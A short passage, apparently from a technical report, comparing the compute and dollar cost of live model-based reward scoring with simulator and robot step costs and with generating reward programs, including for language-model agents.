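Live scoring without a cache is almost never worth the money in a simulator, since it makes each step cost 451 times as much. On the robot, each step costs 2.8 times as much, so the agent would have to learn in about a third of the steps to break even. Generating a program with a 3,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer costs only $0.008, so it breaks even if it saves 1,440 simulator steps or six robot steps.

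The comparison changes again if the agent is a language model, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Every action then already requires a model call, so scoring every state may only multiply the compute per step by a small factor. The factor depends on the sizes of the two models and the length of their answers. Zhao and colleagues' agents had 3 to 7 billion parameters and the scoring model had 32 billion, so scoring may still have used more compute than acting.
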